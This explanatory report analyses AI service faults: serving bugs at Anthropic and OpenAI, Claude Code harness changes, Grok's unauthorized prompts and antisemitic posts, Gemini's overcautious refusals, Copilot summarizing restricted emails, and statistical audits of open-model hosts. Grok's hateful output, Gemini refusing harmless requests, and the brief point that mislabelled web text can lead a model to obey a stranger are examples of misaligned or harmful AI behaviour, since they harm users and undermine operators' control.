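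Anthropic had run benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but its evaluations did not detect the decline. It says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. To illustrate the effect of noise with invented numbers, suppose Sonnet 4 normally gets 80% of an evaluation's questions right, but only 60% on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points. By the approximation used for Google Play's install rate, detecting that drop reliably takes about 1 million questions before the change and 1 million after it. With 16% misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, and detecting the drop takes about 2,500 questions each time. An engineer who sent the same questions to each group of servers separately would need only about 64 questions per group, because the gap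 between the groups would be 20 points.

On these numbers, the fault would have been easy to measure on the affected servers but almost impossible to detect in the average. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the real drop in quality may have been smaller.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read people's conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the answers that had gone wrong. The rule is a good one, and a company can avoid some of the delay by sending its own test questions through the live system, which does not require reading anyone's messages.

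### The promised remedies

Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. Running evaluations on the live system is probably the most useful of these changes, since even a sensitive test can't detect a routing bug if it bypasses the router.

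InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests. The published code for the compiler bug only printed its results, and the remedies relied mainly on more evaluations. This criticism is good, because a program could feed the selection step thousands of made-up probability lists and confirm that it always keeps the most probable token, without judging whether an answer is good. The test would have to run on TPUs, inside the full program and at many batch sizes, because the bug disappeared under other conditions. A similar check on a sample of live requests would avoid guessing those conditions in advance.

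Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether using three kinds of chip was worth the trouble. Anthropic says it needs them for capacity and to serve users around the world. Todd Underwood, co-author of the study of Google's pipeline outages and by then Anthropic's head of reliability, wrote that the company also had capacity problems through much of July and August. Using fewer kinds of chip might have prevented some wrong answers but caused more failed requests.

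### ChatGPT's caching bug, March 2023

Faults in serving software can also harm users without changing the model's answers. On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traced this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that connected the company's servers to a cache, a fast store of recently used data.

The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. On each connection, a server sent a request, read the reply and returned the connection to the pool. If the server canceled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed on the connection. For example, if Ana's request for her account details was canceled this way and Ben's request used the same connection next, the server would read Ana's reply as the answer to Ben's request. Usually the data would be of the wrong type and Ben would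 get an error message, but if he had also asked for account details, he would see Ana's.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a change to its servers that accidentally caused many more canceled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI thought that extremely few people had their data seen by someone else.

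OpenAI took ChatGPT offline the same day. A stranger's conversations appearing in a user's account are an obvious fault, but a user who gets a poor answer usually can't tell whether a faulty server or an ordinary model mistake caused it.

OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it. The check is the better protection because it doesn't depend on finding every bug in the library. selfboot (2023) describes several attempts to fix the problem, and a commenter on flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation* could still reproduce it in a later version.

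### Serving faults at other companies in 2026

In 2026 Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, published an account of similar symptoms in its GLM-5 models, which handle hundreds of millions of calls a day from coding agents. According to openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users doing complex programming tasks reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters, and the problems arose under heavy load. This makes it more plausible that a serving fault can degrade answers at busy times without anyone intending it.

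*Ekka* (2026), a University of Washington project on diagnosing silent errors in inference engines, attributes these errors to the software's rapid pace of change. Developers continually add optimizations to engines such as vLLM, and each one can introduce a silent error.

Faults that produce an error message tend to be much easier to deal with. LiteLLM is a program that passes applications' requests to many companies' models. In February 2026, it sent other providers optional settings meant for Anthropic's own API, and they rejected the requests. The incident lasted about three hours, according to LiteLLM (2026), while Anthropic's routing bug went 30 days before its first fix.

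### What a company's own account can establish

Like CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's reports, these postmortems are good evidence of how the faults worked, and outsiders can sometimes check parts of them. Anthropic gave Google's compiler engineers a short program that reproduced the top-k bug, and anyone could read redis-py's code. A company has little reason to invent embarrassing mistakes, so its admissions deserve more trust than its denials. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can verify its claim that it never weakens its models to save money.

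The size of the harm is harder to establish. Anthropic gives the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, but no comparable figures for the wrong characters or the top-k bug. It also doesn't report what happened to people who relied on the answers. Readers can't convert OpenAI's 1.2% into a number of people because the company didn't publish the number of active subscribers.

Early accounts can also be wrong about the causes. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) described two bugs that the company had fixed, while it was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of them. The postmortem of September 17 described three bugs. It gives both August 25 and August 26 as the date of the change that exposed the top-k bug, a one-day discrepancy that could mislead someone trying to match complaints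 with software changes.

Public pressure seems to affect how much a company discloses. On September 9, a frustrated customer demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (I Like Kill Nerds, 2025). Anthropic's postmortem eight days later included routing percentages and many dates, but no change logs. Kellogg appreciated the detail but called it the minimum level of transparency.

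Companies publish no postmortem for many incidents. When several Claude models returned errors for 80 minutes in September 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reported that engineers had identified the cause but did not state it. Anthropic had published another postmortem in April 2026, about changes to its coding products that did not affect the API.

Businesses that build products on these models may not learn the cause of a fault either. When Amigo, one such business, began getting garbled text from a model, it moved the traffic to another cloud region while its supplier investigated. It finally ended the problem by switching the affected prompts to a different model, GPT 5.1.

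## Company postmortems of faults in prompts, retrieval and the code around assistants

In April 2026 Anthropic traced another wave of complaints about Claude to the Claude Code harness. The servers running the models were working normally. Faults in a harness change what the model reads or what happens to its answer.

### Text that users don't see

A user's question may be only a few of the several thousand words that the model reads. Vaughan's *The Goblin Incident* (2026) reports that the system prompt OpenAI shipped with its Codex programming assistant for GPT-5.5 was 3,500 words long. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) describes the system prompt as the main control that product teams have over an assistant. The prompt sets the assistant's identity, tools and output format, and specifies when it should refuse a request.

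Other hidden text varies between requests. In prompt rewriting, software (often another model) changes or expands the user's words before they reach the main model. An image generator might turn "a dog in a park" into a paragraph about the breed, the light and the camera angle. Retrieval adds documents, web pages or social media posts, often written by strangers. In a long session, the harness sends back the model's earlier reasoning, so that the reasons for each step remain available to the model.

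The model reads all of this as one sequence of tokens, and any line can affect the probability of every token after it, including in conversations the line's author never considered. A new line in the system prompt enters every conversation at once. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and the line spoils 1 in 1,000, that is 10,000 spoiled conversations a day. A tester who read 100 conversations would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

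After the model answers, post-processing software may block, shorten or reformat the text, or find a tool call in it and carry it out. Filter failures were rare among Microsoft's severe incidents, but the code that interprets answers can fail too. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a case involving LangChain, a library for building agents. It expected a particular format and stopped with an error when a model replied with an ordinary greeting.

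### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March and published its findings on April 23. It had made three changes, which affected different users at different times.

| Change | In effect | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | A decision |
| Clearing old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | A bug |
| Word limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | A decision with an unexpected effect |

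The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change inside the product, but most kept the new default, and many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default after 34 days and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". The software worked as intended throughout, so this was not a conventional fault, and no code review would have caught it.

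### A bug that took three messages to show

Claude Code sends the conversation so far with every request. To save money, Anthropic caches text it has recently processed, but drops it after a period of inactivity. When a user returns to an old session, Anthropic has to process the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token session, where one message could use up much of a user's allowance. His explanation appears in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

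Anthropic therefore decided to remove most of Claude's old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. The first request after the break was meant to keep only the latest block of reasoning, and later requests would again include all new reasoning. A bug kept the instruction to keep only one block in effect for the rest of the session.

Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and sends Claude three messages about a billing program, and Claude writes one block of reasoning for each.

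| Message after the break | New reasoning Claude should see | New reasoning it sees |
|---|---|---|
| First | None yet | None yet |
| Second | From the first message | From the first message |
| Third | From the first and second messages | From the second message only |

In the first message, the programmer asks Claude to support invoices in euros. Claude reasons that the payroll program also uses the existing rounding function, so it writes a separate one for euros. The second message asks for tests, and Claude can still see its reasoning for keeping two functions. The third asks it to remove duplicate code. Claude can see both functions and the earlier messages, but no longer its reasoning about payroll. It merges the two functions, and the company starts paying people the wrong wages. Even a good model could make this mistake, because merging the functions was reasonable given what it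 could read.

The effect was worse when a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool. The message counted as a new turn, so Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current task. Removing text from every request also meant that requests no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast, so the change probably increased processing, though it was meant to reduce it.

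The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic also says that the bug occurred only in a "corner case", sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but such sessions were common for some users. Willison, a software developer, had 11 open and estimated spending more time in them than in recently started ones.

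A fairly simple test could have caught the bug without judging answer quality. The test would have simulated an hour's break, sent three messages and checked that the third request still contained the reasoning from the first. A test that stopped after the first request would have missed the bug.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its AI code reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 missed it. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the bug, so customers could not have used it to check such a change then.

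### The word limit that passed weeks of tests

Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot. Before releasing it, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the length limit lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it.

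Anthropic doesn't explain why shorter comments led to worse code. One possible reason is that the model rereads the text between tool calls at later steps and uses it as working notes. An exact limit may also have a strong effect on what models write. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), most models changed their solution to a programming task when researchers added a clear numerical limit, but often didn't when the edits were subtler.

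Random variation in an evaluation can hide a drop this small, as with the server faults of 2025. An average can also hide a large decline in one kind of work. For example, a 15-point drop on a fifth of the tasks lowers the overall score by only 3 points, and tests that include no such tasks would show no drop. *CASPER* (2026) therefore proposes checking groups of similar test cases separately.

Other harnesses have the same problem. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source harness, using the same model and running each of 50 programming tasks twice. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend. The researchers attribute this variation to the harness, but part of it was probably luck, because the two runs of a task gave different outcomes 12.3% of the time.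 By a rough calculation, that much randomness would spread the scores of 35 identical releases from about 25% to 36%.

The researchers' evidence on token use is more convincing. The first nine releases used an average of about 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest ones used nearly 668,000 without solving more tasks. The project had more than 300 automated tests, but none of them measured how well the agent solved realistic tasks or how many tokens it used. The researchers traced some declines to specific changes, all of which had passed those tests.

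Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will also gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality, and have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* similarly describes moving all employees to the same setup as outside users while the company investigated complaints about Codex. But Vaughan (2026) reports that a Codex release in July 2026 still had to undo a prompt change that had passed all automated checks.

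Outsiders had more evidence in this case than in most, because Claude Code saves session files on users' computers. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 of these files and found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it sooner, with less reasoning. This fits both the lower effort setting and the lost reasoning. A useful check would be to compare sessions from April 10 to 16, when none of the three changes was in effect for users with the latest version.

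Willison concluded that the models "were not to blame" and that three issues in the harness were. This fairly describes where Anthropic made its repairs, but only the history-clearing change was a conventional software fault. Claude Code sent the word limit exactly as Anthropic had written it, and the harm came from how the models responded to it.

### An unauthorized line in Grok's prompt

Anthropic spent weeks testing the release that introduced Claude Code's word limit. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructions twice reached the chatbot Grok without the company's approval or by accident. Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, so thousands of people could see the results immediately.

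On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one case in which a user had asked about a baseball player's salary. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat published in full, that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed xAI's review process.

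xAI did not name the person or publish the text of the change. Grok told users what its instructions had supposedly been, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt is poor evidence, since models can invent such details. It is therefore unclear whether the person meant Grok to raise the subject everywhere or wrote a clumsy instruction about one topic.

This incident is hard to classify as either a fault or a decision. Somebody chose to change the prompt without the company's approval, so from xAI's point of view the system departed from what its builders intended. More testing would have done little to stop a person who could skip the tests. A better defense would be software that blocks any change to the prompt until a second person approves it. xAI promised additional checks of this kind, as well as round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's prompts.

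According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an xAI engineer had made a similar change in February 2025, telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users discovered that instruction too.

### Whether Grok's July 2025 posts were "independent" of the model

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that prepared Grok's input had accidentally added deprecated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. As at Knight Capital, an update had brought something obsolete back into use. xAI noticed the offensive replies the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours.

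The company removed instructions one at a time to see which ones mattered, much as Anthropic did with Claude Code's prompt, and identified three. The first was to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend politically correct people. The second was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok repeat hateful views from earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused.

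xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted by Wccftech. If the company's tests were sound, the instructions were necessary for the harm, and removing them was a real repair. But this doesn't make the model irrelevant. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews. They had this effect because of how Grok's model had learned to weigh an instruction to be engaging against whatever it had learned about hate speech. xAI's own account says that the lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances. A more robust model might have become rude and informal without praising Hitler.

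By the counterfactual test, the accidental update and the model's learned behavior were probably both necessary. xAI could have supported its claim by giving the same instructions and threads to several other models. If most of them had also praised Hitler, the instructions would be the main cause. The company hasn't published such a comparison.

Musk's first explanation also suggested a fault in the model. He wrote on July 9 that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said at about the same time that a real fix would probably require retraining, and that editing the instructions might only make Grok's behavior "a little bit better". Value the Markets reported the comments in *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Ringer spoke before xAI published its findings and assumed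 that the posts came from an early release of Grok 4, so Ringer's view of the cause is an informed guess.

A separate objection is that xAI wanted Grok to be provocative. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if good evidence supported them, and also told it to assume that the media were biased. These deliberate instructions make it harder to treat the incident as a purely accidental departure from a cautious design. They don't show that xAI intended the posts of July 8, however, and the requirement for evidence is a meaningful difference from the deprecated lines.

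### Gemini's images and the meaning of "tuning"

An earlier failure at Google is even harder to attribute to either the model or the software around it. In February 2024, three weeks after adding image generation to its Gemini assistant, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Gemini had produced some plainly inaccurate historical images and refused some harmless requests.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google attributed the faults to two causes. It had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players, for example, may want to see a range. But it had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and treated ordinary requests as sensitive.

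"Tuning" could mean further training of the model or changes to the software around it, such as prompt rewriting. Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, doesn't mention rewriting. A program that added "of various ethnicities" to every request for a picture of people would also add it to a request for a medieval English king, unless someone had written an exception. Training that rewarded varied images too broadly could produce the same picture, so users could not tell which was the cause.

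In either case, Google intended the variety, but not in historical scenes. Testers could have found the problem by asking for images of a few dozen historical subjects. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better evaluations and launch processes.

### Wrong pages, forbidden emails and a broken router

Retrieval can bring the results of an earlier failure back into a model's answers. Soon after the July 2025 incident, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, searched the web when users asked for its surname, because it didn't have one. The search results included the viral "MechaHitler" meme, and Grok sometimes gave that as its answer. In response, xAI added lines to the prompt, quoted in Willison (2025), telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and not to search for such information. The search tool had worked properly,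 so the problem was mostly how the model used the results, but xAI could reduce it by changing the prompt.

A case at Microsoft in January 2026 was much more clearly a software fault. Companies can label emails as confidential and set policies that keep automated systems from reading them. Microsoft's Copilot Chat nevertheless summarized labelled emails from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026), Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" first identified on January 21. In a statement published by WFMD, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the affected emails were ones the user had written. The summaries may have been accurate, but retrieval gave the model text it should never have received, and a better model would not have fixed that.

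Some assistants also choose which model will answer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used a router to send some questions to a fast model and others to one that reasoned for longer (Fortune, 2025). The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "autoswitcher" had been broken for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This was a conventional software fault. Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose between models, which is a design decision, and promised to make it clearer to users which model was answering.

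### Disputes over who should fix the problem

Developers and users often disagree about whether to blame the model or the harness. Chen, Chen and colleagues examined 3,037 bug reports from four agent projects and found 255, or 8.4%, in which the failure required both a particular model response and poor handling of it by the harness. Of these failures, 108 were silent. In one, Codex summarized a long conversation but left out edits the agent had already made, and the agent then wrote a new plan as if it had just started.

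Users often asked for safeguards in the harness, while developers sometimes replied that the model was at fault. Both can be right, because either a better summary or a model that checked the files before planning might have prevented the Codex failure. The 8.4% figure covers only reports that attracted enough discussion, so it does not measure how common such failures are in use.

Here too, the type of repair is a poor guide to the type of fault. Vaughan describes how, during training, GPT-5.5 picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI found the cause only after training had begun, so it suppressed the habit by adding a line to Codex's system prompt telling the model not to talk about such creatures.

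Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a change is in the model or the software around it by testing the same model through two routes. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test of how favorably Grok 4 rated a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the scores it gave on the website ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, although xAI had not announced a new version. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times. If the website and the API used the same weights, which only xAI can confirm, the change came from the prompt or other software behind the website.

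## Tests of the same open model across different hosts

Outsiders can check much more with an open-weight model than they could with Grok, because the developer publishes the weights. Many companies sell access to the same published model, and a researcher can also run it on rented machines as a reference. If one host's answers are consistently worse than the reference, the cause must be the host's serving stack, its settings or a change it made to the weights, since both copies went through the same training.

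Comparing hosts is a natural experiment, but not a perfectly controlled one, because two hosts may use the same name for slightly different things. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) distinguishes between claims about the exact weights, a named variant such as a dated release, and a whole model family. Hosts also differ in how much text they accept as input, which safety filters they add and how many bits they use for each weight.

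### One question at token level

A model's developer usually writes its chat template, and each host's software then has to apply it correctly. Suppose a user asks "Is 91 prime?" and the tokenizer converts the question to the numbers 50 to 53. The template adds token 1 to mark the start of the text, 2 to open the user's turn, 3 to open the assistant's turn and 4 to end a turn. (Real models use other numbers.)

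| Version | Tokens the model reads |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1 2 50 51 52 53 4 3 |
| Duplicated start marker | 1 1 2 50 51 52 53 4 3 |
| Missing end-of-turn marker | 1 2 50 51 52 53 3 |
| Wrong role labels | 1 3 50 51 52 53 4 2 |

A duplicated start marker typically appears when the template and the tokenizer each add one. The question is still intact, so the effect may be too small to notice, although the model's training included few such strings.

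Without the end-of-turn marker, the model has a weaker signal that the user has finished. The problem is likely to be worse in a long conversation, where the model's earlier answers also lack the marker. The model may copy them and keep writing after its answer is complete, perhaps generating the user's next question.

If the role labels are swapped, the last token marks the start of the user's next message, so the model may ask something instead of answering. A wrong label can also be a security problem, because the model may obey a stranger's web page if the software labels it as the operator's instructions.

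None of these mistakes causes an error message. The published template can also be wrong. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user reported that the template distributed with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b differed from OpenAI's description of the format, mostly in how it handled tool calls.

### Tokenizer mismatches and rounded weights

A prompt can be correct as text and still reach the model as the wrong tokens. If a host's tokenizer doesn't recognize the end-of-turn marker as one special token, it splits the marker into ordinary letters and punctuation, and the model receives several fragments instead of token 4.

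A tokenizer can also split the same word in more than one way. Suppose a model generates "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", and the harness saves the text. When the harness sends it back, the tokenizer might split it into "unh" and "appy". The model then receives the same text as tokens it never generated. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains why this matters for reinforcement learning on agents, where the training program needs the exact tokens the model generated.

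Quantization changes a model's weights by rounding them. Suppose a model computes a token's score by adding four weights, 0.12, −0.53, 0.91 and 0.04, which gives 0.54. A 4-bit format with 15 evenly spaced values from −0.91 to 0.91 has steps of 0.13. It stores the weights as 0.13, −0.52, 0.91 and 0, so the score becomes 0.52. If another token scores 0.53 in both versions, the rounding changes which token ranks first, which changes the answer at temperature zero. At temperature 1, the effect is tiny because the two tokens are almost equally likely both before and after rounding.

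The rounding error also depends on how a host quantizes. In this example, an 8-bit format would have steps of about 0.007. If the third weight were 9.1 instead of 0.91, the 4-bit steps would grow to 1.3 and the other three weights would all round to zero.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish answers by four models from answers by 8-bit versions of the same models. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing, although the same method can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. Users are therefore unlikely to notice this kind of quantization from an answer's style. The result is little evidence of how accurate the 8-bit versions are, since two answers can read alike when only one is correct.

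### Tool calls in Kimi K2

Tool calls are a sensitive test of a serving stack because one wrong character can make a call unusable. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, found that its model worked much better on some hosts than on others. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a host 4,000 requests and checks whether each tool call has a valid format. It also compares when the host's copy calls a tool with when Moonshot's own API does. The agreement score combines the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's API also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host made. Some of the results from November 2025 were:

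| Host or engine | Tool calls | Valid calls | Agreement on when to call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Every tool call the model made on Groq was valid, but it often called a tool when the model on Moonshot's API did not, or failed to call one when the model on Moonshot's API did.

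vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that only 218 calls worked through vLLM at first, compared with 1,286 through Moonshot's API. An engineer then built the prompts outside vLLM and sent the finished strings to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

vLLM had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, token 3 in the example above. Kimi's template code accepted the instruction to add this marker only as an undeclared extra option, and vLLM discarded undeclared options for security. Instead of starting a reply, the model simply continued the conversation as plain text. Neither choice was unreasonable, but together they broke the prompt.

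The engineer found two more faults. When an old message was empty, vLLM converted it to a list, and the template printed the list's program code into the prompt. The model sometimes labelled a tool call "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2", and vLLM's parser then threw away the whole call. According to the Kimi team, the model tends to copy such labels from earlier messages from other systems. Moonshot's API corrects old labels before the model reads them.

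After the repairs, 1,007 calls were valid (the post also gives 971). The model's weights did not change, so most of the improvement must have come from the template and the software around it.

In many of the remaining 318 errors, the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available in the current request. Moonshot's API has a component, the Enforcer, that stops the model from writing the name of an unavailable tool, and vLLM had nothing similar. By the counterfactual test, these errors are learned behavior that Moonshot's customers don't see because the Enforcer blocks it.

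SGLang (another open-source engine) and four commercial hosts also had between 72% and 76% valid calls. They probably lacked the same safeguard. If so, Moonshot's perfect score measures the model and the Enforcer together, and those hosts may have been running the published weights correctly.

After Moonshot released its next model, K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced a significant portion of them to incorrect sampling settings. Its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p threshold of 0.95 when the model is reasoning. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of six checks, released with Kimi K2.6. One uses long mathematics problems to expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is a small expense for a host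 but not for most customers.

Moonshot AI competes with the hosts it grades, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* advertises Moonshot's own API alongside the results. The verifier is open source, so a host that doubts its score can at least rerun the test.

### Host-by-host scores for gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also performed differently across hosts soon after its release in August 2025. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave each host's copy a 30-question mathematics exam 32 times. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six hosts scored 93.3%, but Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

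Lucas Pickup of Microsoft said Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort even if the customer had asked for high. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. This is strong evidence of a conventional fault, because the host confirmed the cause and the repair closed the gap. CompactifAI's low score probably reflects a deliberate choice, since the company openly sells heavily compressed models, although it advertised that they kept their original accuracy. Amazon's score was 80% on August 20 and was still unexplained.

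Artificial Analysis (2026) has since launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each host with the company's own reference copy of the official weights. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the reference copy runs at the highest precision recommended for the model, which for gpt-oss-120b includes weights in a 4-bit format. The index averages three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 very hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents. A host that matches the reference copy scores 100%.

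The first results, in August 2026, again suggested that settings and parsing caused the differences between hosts. Some gpt-oss-120b hosts scored 22% on the tool-calling tasks, compared with 37% for the reference. The hosts of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with the tightest limits on answer length scored no more than half as high as the reference on the hard questions, because the limit cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

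Because the index is an average, it can hide a serious fault. A host that scored 22% on tool calls and matched the reference on the other two tests would still have an index of about 86%. An agent on that host would make far more mistakes than a reader would expect from the index.

By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 hosts. Google Vertex scored 78% and Together AI 81%, while the other 13 scored between 90% and 104%. Amazon scored highest. On the mathematics exam in 2025, Amazon had been near the bottom and Together among the leaders. The two tests measure different skills, but the reversal is a good reason not to rely on an old result for any host.

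### How a statistical audit works

A statistical audit checks whether a host's answers follow the same probabilities as the reference's, so unlike a benchmark, it doesn't need questions with known answers. One answer reveals little because samplers choose partly at random, so the auditor sends each prompt many times. Settings meant to remove this randomness don't always work. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs with such settings.

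Suppose an auditor asks for the name of a fruit. The reference answers "apple" 60% of the time and "pear" 40%, while the host answers "apple" 80% of the time and "pear" 20%. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two from the host match with probability 0.68. One from each matches with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. A standard measure of the distance between them is

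0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

If both sources had the same probabilities, the distance would be zero, but in a real sample it would differ slightly from zero by chance. To estimate how large a distance chance alone could produce, auditors commonly pool all the answers, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 1% of the random divisions give a distance as large as the original one, the auditor concludes that the host differs from the reference.

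*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this idea to longer answers by counting the positions at which two answers match. With an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization, about 77% of the time. It detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers much less often. When run on four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (one model at one host). Most audits cost well under a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model gave answers about as far from those of Meta's weights as the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were.

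Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses his role in the company and states that Together didn't see the results before publication. Together disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass doesn't prove that a host runs unmodified weights.

### Why honest hosts fail audits

Later researchers found that tests like this can wrongly flag honest hosts. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a host's own system prompt changes the wording of answers enough to make the model look like a different one. It therefore compares which tool a model chooses in a given situation, because small changes to a prompt rarely affect that choice. Its test distinguished all 630 pairs of models it was tried on.

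*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for hosts that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. It scores how unlikely each answer would be from the advertised model. A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the scores together, so the test first removes any shift that affects the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score as very unlikely, and flags the host if there are more than normally occur in configurations that use only the advertised model.

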